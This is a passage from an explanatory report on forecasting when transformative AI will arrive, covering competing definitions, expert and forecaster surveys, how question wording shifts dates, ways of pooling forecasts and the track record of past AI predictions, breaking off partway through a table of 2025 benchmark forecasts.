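# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and the signals that it is near

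## What transformative AI means and why its date matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Serious estimates of when it will arrive range from the next few years to after 2100. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but a good part of it comes from people using the same terms for different events, so the estimates are hard to interpret until those terms are defined.

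### The definitions

The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" those two revolutions. This leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. Any one of these would be enough:

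- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

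The condition about jobs can be met if systems could do the work at a given price, even if employers haven't replaced anyone. The original definition therefore mixes a change in the world with an ability that might produce one, and Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people took the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business, a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy meant. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

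*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of transformative change to make the term less vague. Change at every level is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. AI would be "narrowly transformative" if it permanently changed one area but left much of life alone, as nuclear weapons did with warfare. It would be "transformative" if it affected most parts of life and raised productivity across the economy, as electricity did. It would be "radically transformative" if it changed the course of long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

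Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's highest level, radical transformation, is therefore what Karnofsky simply calls transformative AI. Someone who predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity is predicting less than transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which is how this report uses the term from here on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also suggest that AI might reach the radical level without passing through the milder ones first, so people watching for signals would not get that warning.

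Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, defined transformative AI numerically, as AI that drives gross world product, the total output of the world economy, to grow by 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate, according to a report on economic growth from Open Philanthropy. The definition draws on an analogy with the industrial revolution, when growth also rose about tenfold, from around 0.1% a year to around 1%. At 20% growth the world economy would double in under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

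Statisticians can check a growth rate, but a definition based on one leaves out cases that most people would want to include. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. They describe the effects as transformative, and it would be strange to disagree, yet the growth falls short of Cotra's threshold. AI surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent might meet Karnofsky's definition with no extra growth. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, also cite work by Coyle and Poquiz showing that GDP misses free digital goods and better quality in personalised services. World growth of 20% a year would therefore show that transformative AI had arrived, but growth of 4% would not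 rule it out.

Three related terms describe what AI can do without specifying its effects. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition but lists several others, and none has an accepted test. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that one Google executive dates AGI to the first large language models, while an early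 AGI researcher thinks current systems still need far too much data and computing power to qualify. A statement that AGI is here, or is five years off, therefore conveys very little unless the speaker says what would count as AGI.

The other two terms come from surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so either event could happen without anyone losing a job. The definitions are almost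 identical, but the answers put the two events about seventy years apart. An older survey used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that match a typical human in most professions, a much lower bar, and that definition is still in use. Machines that met either of the 2024 definitions would very probably be transformative, but AI could also transform society without meeting them, through a few fields such as scientific research, while remaining poor at other work such as plumbing.

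### From a capability to a changed society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, a system with some capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes later, when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social change comes later still, when the effects on productivity, jobs or security grow large enough to measure.

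These can be years apart. American factories began adopting electric power decades before manufacturing as a whole became more productive, and the historical studies that Sarma and colleagues cite put the gap at two to four decades. Agrawal and colleagues describe why something similar could happen with AI. Managers have designed most workflows so that nobody has to solve unusual problems, so a sudden supply of cheap, genius-level AI would be of little use until they redesign the work. Physical experiments and regulatory approval also take time.

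AI may well move faster than electricity did. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and capable systems might help with their own deployment. But ChatGPT's rapid spread is weak evidence that the wait after adoption will be short, because the long wait with electricity came after factories had started to adopt it. A delay also doesn't guarantee a gradual arrival. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) points out that uptake can be swift and feel sudden once a technology passes a certain quality.

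An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. This forecast is about a capability, so it could come true while tax receipts and school timetables look much as they do today.

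The order of events matters too. Forethought describes two paths. On one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough inside a laboratory sets off very rapid progress. On the other, AI disrupts the whole economy well before AGI. Job losses would give warning on the second path but would come too late on the first.

### Reading a forecast

A forecast of this kind is best read as a spread of probability over possible dates. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) gave a little more than a 10% chance of arrival by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, here about 2060. Newspapers usually report only the median, which hides how widely the probability is spread. On an older reading of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), a question on a public forecasting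 site, the median was June 2037, but a quarter of the probability lay before the end of August 2029 and another quarter after May 2059, including 11% after 2100.

The median of a forecast also moves later as time passes without transformative AI. Karnofsky's figures give a 10% chance of arrival by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. If 2036 passes without it arriving, the chance of arrival by 2060 falls to 40/90, or 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before 2060. If the probability between 2060 and 2100 is spread evenly, the median moves to the early 2070s, even with no other new evidence.

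Between forecasts, people watch indicators. A leading indicator changes before an event, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Karnofsky gives the example of a pan of water that has been heated from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit. It has no bubbles yet, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212° can see them coming. Similarly, the number of COVID-19 cases in January 2020 was a leading indicator of school closures. The comparison is weaker for AI because nobody knows the equivalent threshold, and Karnofsky himself doubted that experts would agree on what to measure. Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on the event. For example, sales of AI services lag the capability but may lead the change in employment.

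Discussions of AI timelines often refer to compute and benchmarks. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run AI. Changes in compute tend to appear early because companies must buy chips before they can train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. It saturates when the best models score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

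### Where AI stands, and who needs a date

In December 2026 AI is extremely strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer and noticeably weaker where it can't. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An internal model generated the proof, and the company used its public model GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark, according to figures that AGI Society collected, but 72.6% on a test of operating an ordinary computer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). When METR asked models to design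 new evaluations, however, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Who needs a date depends on lead time, the time a preparation takes from decision to effect. A pension fund that enrols a 25-year-old today is making promises about the 2060s and beyond, so it has to consider the whole range of possible dates and the chance that transformative AI never comes. An education ministry is planning for a child who starts school at six in 2027 and leaves at eighteen in 2039. The Metaculus reading above put the chance of arrival before that child leaves at slightly better than even, and no ministry can wait for confirmation and then redo twelve years of schooling. An employment service can hire advisers and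 buy training places within a year or two, so it can wait for signs, provided that some of them appear before transformative AI does. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare.

Estimating the date is difficult for several reasons. The target is unclear because definitions of transformative AI differ. There are no past cases to learn from, whereas an election forecaster has hundreds of polls and many earlier elections. The measures of progress become less useful as models outgrow them. AI now helps to build better AI, which could make past rates of progress a poor guide to future ones. Much of the best evidence is also secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the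 evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Finally, diffusion, the spread of a technology into routine use, can be slow, so even a forecaster who correctly dated the capability would still not know when the social change would come.

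## Asking experts and forecasters for a date

The most direct way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive is to ask people who might know. Few surveys use that term, so most of the dates here are for AGI, high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour. The dates vary by most of a century, partly because the answers are very sensitive to how the question is asked.

### How researchers elicit a date

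A respondent asked only "when will it happen?" gives a single year, which doesn't show how sure they are, so survey designers ask for several points on a probability curve. They either ask how many years it will take for the chance that the event has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ask how likely the event is within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats give three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent, and the researchers fit a smooth curve to them. Someone with settled beliefs would produce the same curve in both formats.

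Grace and colleagues used both formats in the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey. That date had moved by only a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

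The 2022 round was smaller, with 738 respondents from two conferences. That probably doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 researchers from those two conferences held much the same opinions as everyone else. Events between the rounds, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, are a likelier cause.

These are still the latest published results from the series. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace wrote that a 2024 round had taken place and its results were coming soon, but they don't appear to have come out. At least one of the 2023 estimates now looks too long. Respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI disclosed its model's proof for one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem.

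### How the wording moves the date

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw survey answers from 2023. The table gives the median response to each question.

| Question | All tasks (high-level machine intelligence) | All occupations (full automation of labour) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
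| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

In the tasks column, the median answer was 20 years away when the survey team asked for the year with even odds. When they named that same year and asked for the chance, the median answer was only 30%, and it didn't reach 50% until 40 years out. Grace and colleagues had assigned the formats at random, so the two groups differed only in the question they got. After pooling, the even-odds date was 17 years from 2023 in one format and 34 in the other, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

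The gap between the columns, about 70 years after pooling, is larger and harder to justify, because an occupation is a set of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the first round, when 352 researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suggest some possible explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. On Adamczewski's reconstruction, the pooled chance for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. To lower that to 50%, respondents would have to assign a probability of almost 40% to a catastrophe that stops automation for the whole period, and a higher probability if the catastrophe only delayed it. The questions that came before the one about all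 occupations seem a more plausible explanation. They asked respondents to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date. Some respondents may also have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

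Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations, so it gives some support to the earlier date. But the method assumes that progress is steady and that people can judge what fraction of an unfinished job is done.

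Probabilities for remote events depend even more on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of other rare events, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. The effect on arrival dates is surely much smaller, because AI researchers are more used to numbers and the event is less remote. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts dates by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same.

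A ten-year difference between two surveys that ask different questions therefore means very little. A change between two rounds of the same survey is better evidence because the wording stays fixed. So the move from 2060 to 2047 is stronger evidence of how opinion was changing than the 2047 figure is of when the event will happen.

### An expert panel and a forecasting site

The best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The eighth wave ran in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

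LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. This is a higher standard of quality than AGI usually implies, but the definition excludes physical work and lets the system cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the Grace surveys, has to cover every task, including physical ones, and cost less than a person. A delay in robotics would therefore push back the date in the Grace surveys but not LEAP's.

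Conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster says 2047. People tend to drop the condition when they repeat these dates, and it matters. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so the overall chance is roughly 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with truly even odds is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians for different questions needn't come from the same person.)

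The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. An unreleased system inside a company wouldn't count. LEAP asked a similar question in an earlier wave, about what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI matched each of several scenarios. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but a forecast that 23% of panellists will pick a scenario is different from a 23% chance that the scenario comes true. The institute reworded its report after critics objected.

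The same wave included a question that comes much closer to transformative AI. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to that of the agricultural revolution. Superforecasters gave 31.5%. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

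The AGI question implies a lower chance, only about 20% by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because the 35% is an average, which a few confident people can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. The panel vote may also push the AGI date later. But the experts may simply believe, reasonably, that AI could transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. For someone preparing for the transformation, the 35% is the more relevant figure.

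Metaculus takes a different approach, with public questions that anyone can answer and update at any time. Its main AGI question sets four conditions for a single system:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can send text, images and audio.
- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions.
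- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A second question, on "weakly general" AI, drops the robot and sets easier tests, including an old Atari game. Rules like these make the question easier to settle than a panel vote would, but they may test the wrong abilities. The main question is too strict for anyone interested in office work or research, because it includes the model car. It is also too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to manage a project over several weeks. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on questions of this kind fell from 50 years ahead to about five, counting from 2025.

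Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that the Metaculus community and several well-known forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, including two from the AI Futures Project, whose dates come from an explicit model. Between January and April 2026, everyone in its comparison who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Even a year-old forecast may therefore no longer represent what its author thinks.

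### Knowledge, skill and who answers

AI researchers know the technology, but there is little evidence that they forecast well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that answers this scattered can't mostly be right. Knowing a field can even mislead forecasters. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in their own category, "computer and mathematical" work, ahead of health care and management. Computing has since been one of the areas where AI advances fastest.

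Superforecasters are known for their forecasting skill rather than their knowledge of AI. Most earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years. But they developed that skill on questions that resolve soon enough to provide feedback, and nobody has had feedback on a forecast for 2047. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while a small group of experts gave 45.5%. In LEAP's 2026 wave, the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts'. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but superforecasters seem to have changed their forecasts more than experts did. That is a reason to give some weight to domain knowledge, at least for judging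 the direction of change. Both groups have a mixed record of accuracy on AI.

A survey's results depend as much on who replies as on who is invited. Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 had 170 respondents. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI, who were also the most willing to answer, and only 29 respondents were among the most-cited researchers in AI. People who attend an AGI conference presumably already think AGI is worth working on.

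Grace's team tried to avoid this problem by paying respondents $50, sending reminders and describing the topic only vaguely. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also found that people who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than other groups. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than others, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. With a response rate of 15%, respondents may still differ from non-respondents in ways that nobody measured.

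Surveys can give very different results when respondents select themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who volunteered to forecast AI developments, most of them fairly new to the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Grace's researchers gave 2047 for the same definition. The volunteers answered later, after more progress, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Metaculus users are also volunteers and are probably more interested in AI than most people, so their early dates should be discounted for the same reason.

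### Incentives and self-fulfilling forecasts

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and use the best tools all day, but they also have reasons to believe in fast progress. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff largely the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*. By 2030, 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The researchers fed the answers into an economic model, which gave a median implied US growth rate for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The staff figure is not far below the 20% growth in the world economy that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires.

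In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups differed in how capable they thought AI would become and how much time they thought it would save. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff.

This result has several possible explanations. Staff may know something that the public doesn't. They may also be generalising from software work, where AI helps most, to a world where most work is different. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so employees who own shares gain if investors believe that powerful AI is close. The survey can't separate these explanations. Staff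 are worth listening to on what current systems can do, because outsiders can often check those claims. Their dates deserve more caution, and public statements by executives who are raising capital deserve even more.

Other forecasters have incentives too. A professor who predicts AGI in three years risks looking foolish to colleagues, and a safety researcher's work seems more urgent if AGI is near. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared five kinds of forecaster and concluded that each had weaknesses and none was especially reliable, though all had moved their dates earlier.

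Forecasts can also change the thing they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that influential forecasting models increasingly shape investment in AI. If a well-known forecast puts AGI in 2030, investors who believe it may pay for more chips and data centres, so companies train larger models sooner and AGI may come earlier. An alarming forecast can instead delay AGI if it persuades governments to slow development. Both effects make it harder to use investment to check a forecast, because spending prompted by the forecast doesn't confirm it.

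### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Someone who has to plan needs to combine these conflicting forecasts into one. Suppose three people give the probabilities below that AGI will have arrived by each date. The last four rows show the results of different ways of combining them, using linear interpolation between the given dates.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
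| Forecaster A | 50% | 90% | 98% | 2030 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 30% | 70% | 2050 |
| Forecaster C | 1% | 5% | 20% | 2100 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 20% | 42% | 63% | about 2048 |
| Median of the probabilities | 10% | 30% | 70% | 2050 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 9% | 37% | 75% | about 2047 |
| Mean of the three even-odds years | – | – | – | 2060 |

Taking the mean of the years that respondents give is the worst way to combine their forecasts. One person who answers "in 10,000 years" can move the mean thousands of years into the future, and some respondents to the Grace survey answered "never". The other methods nearly agree on the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, but their estimates of the chance of arrival by 2030 differ by a factor of two.

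For three forecasters, the geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of the product of their odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). For 2030 the odds are 1, 1/9 and 1/99. Their product is about 0.00112 and its cube root is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 9%. Extreme answers affect this result strongly. If C's 1% became 0.01%, the pooled chance would fall from 9% to about 2%, while the ordinary mean would barely move. This sensitivity is useful if C has good reasons for such confidence, but harmful if C is overconfident. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. For this reason Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to the Grace survey, where many respondents' curves run almost to 0% or 100%.

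Grace and colleagues pool the answers by taking the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence, and also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using the mean, and only the question about full automation of labour, puts the 80% date at 2843, because a minority think it may never happen. For dates late in this century, answers to that question cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled figure of around 50% matches almost nobody's opinion.

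The mean of the probabilities is usually the best choice for planning. If A, B and C are equally likely to be right, the chance of AGI by 2030 is the average of their answers, 20%. The median would be only 10% because it ignores how early A's forecast is, and early dates leave the least time to prepare. Equal weights are only a starting point, and a planner could reasonably give less weight to volunteers, people with a stake in the outcome, and forecasts from before 2026.

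Adding more forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across surveys, prediction markets and models. But the people making these forecasts all saw the release of ChatGPT, study the same benchmark charts and read one another's forecasts. They could therefore all be wrong in the same direction, and a hundred of their forecasts may contain little more information than ten.

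## How past AI forecasts have fared

The obvious way to weight forecasters when pooling their forecasts is by how their earlier ones turned out. Transformative AI hasn't happened, so nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly, but people have published dates for human-level AI since 1950, and more recently they have made many forecasts about smaller steps that can now be checked.

### Scoring a forecast

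Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling apart the events that happen from those that don't. For each question, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here is an invented example:

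| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI model pass a certain exam this year? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will a certain AI company sell shares to the public? | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Will unemployment exceed 8%? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18 |

This forecaster did somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. If they had said 99% on the second question, their score would have been 0.34. Exaggeration also worsens scores on average. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

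A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions were, so it is fair to compare only forecasters who answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record shows no skill.

The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 60%. If it arrives, the second gets the better score, but the first may just have been unlucky, since events that deserve a 30% forecast happen three times in ten. The result would also come too late to help anyone prepare. Forecasters therefore have to be judged on old predictions whose dates have passed and on forecasts of smaller events.

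### Old predictions of human-level AI

Many early predictions gave dates that were too soon. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would pass his test of imitating a person about 30% of the time.

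*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, given in 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

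That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was in both groups because he gave reasons for his date only some of the time. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers. The groups therefore do give different dates, but we can't tell from the data which is more accurate, because none of the predicted machines had appeared.

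Forecasters still favored dates about two decades away after the correction. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough off that nobody will hold the author to it. Armstrong and Sotala also expected forecasts to be poor no matter who makes them, because the task is a one-off and neither experts nor superforecasters get timely feedback on it.

The failed predictions probably make early researchers look worse at forecasting than they were. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so the failures were necessarily among the more optimistic predictions. People who publish predictions may also be unusually optimistic. Donald Michie's 1970s survey included about ten times as many people as there are known published predictions from before 1980, and most of the computer scientists in it didn't expect human-level AI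 by 2014.

### The 2016 survey's milestones

Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones had come sooner than predicted, and six had come later or were overdue. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been almost sure it would do by then.

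*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* gives the same forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if the surveyed researchers had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had brought every milestone closer by the same factor. By the paper's count, they expected AI to reach 9 milestones and it reached 10. The survey asked for dates by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and someone who assigned those probabilities at random would score about 0.36. The researchers clearly beat that, but only narrowly beat the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The score also depends on which milestones AI had reached, and people disagree about that. Counting the history essay as done, as Alexander does, would worsen the score to 0.24.

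Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

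Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. An answer of "about six years" happened to be right for many tasks in 2016 but was wrong for the same tasks by 2022.

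Nobody could score the longest-range forecasts in 2023, and some of them turned out to be the furthest off. The 2016 group gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by 2066, and the 2022 group gave the same odds for 2037. AI was solving major open problems by 2026, so those dates were about 40 and 11 years too late.

### Contests with short deadlines

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 also included short-term questions. It had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome, from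 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

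Better language models produced all four of these results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

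The 421 volunteers who made public forecasts for 2025 did better on benchmarks. These are the median forecasts and results that Epoch AI reported:

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
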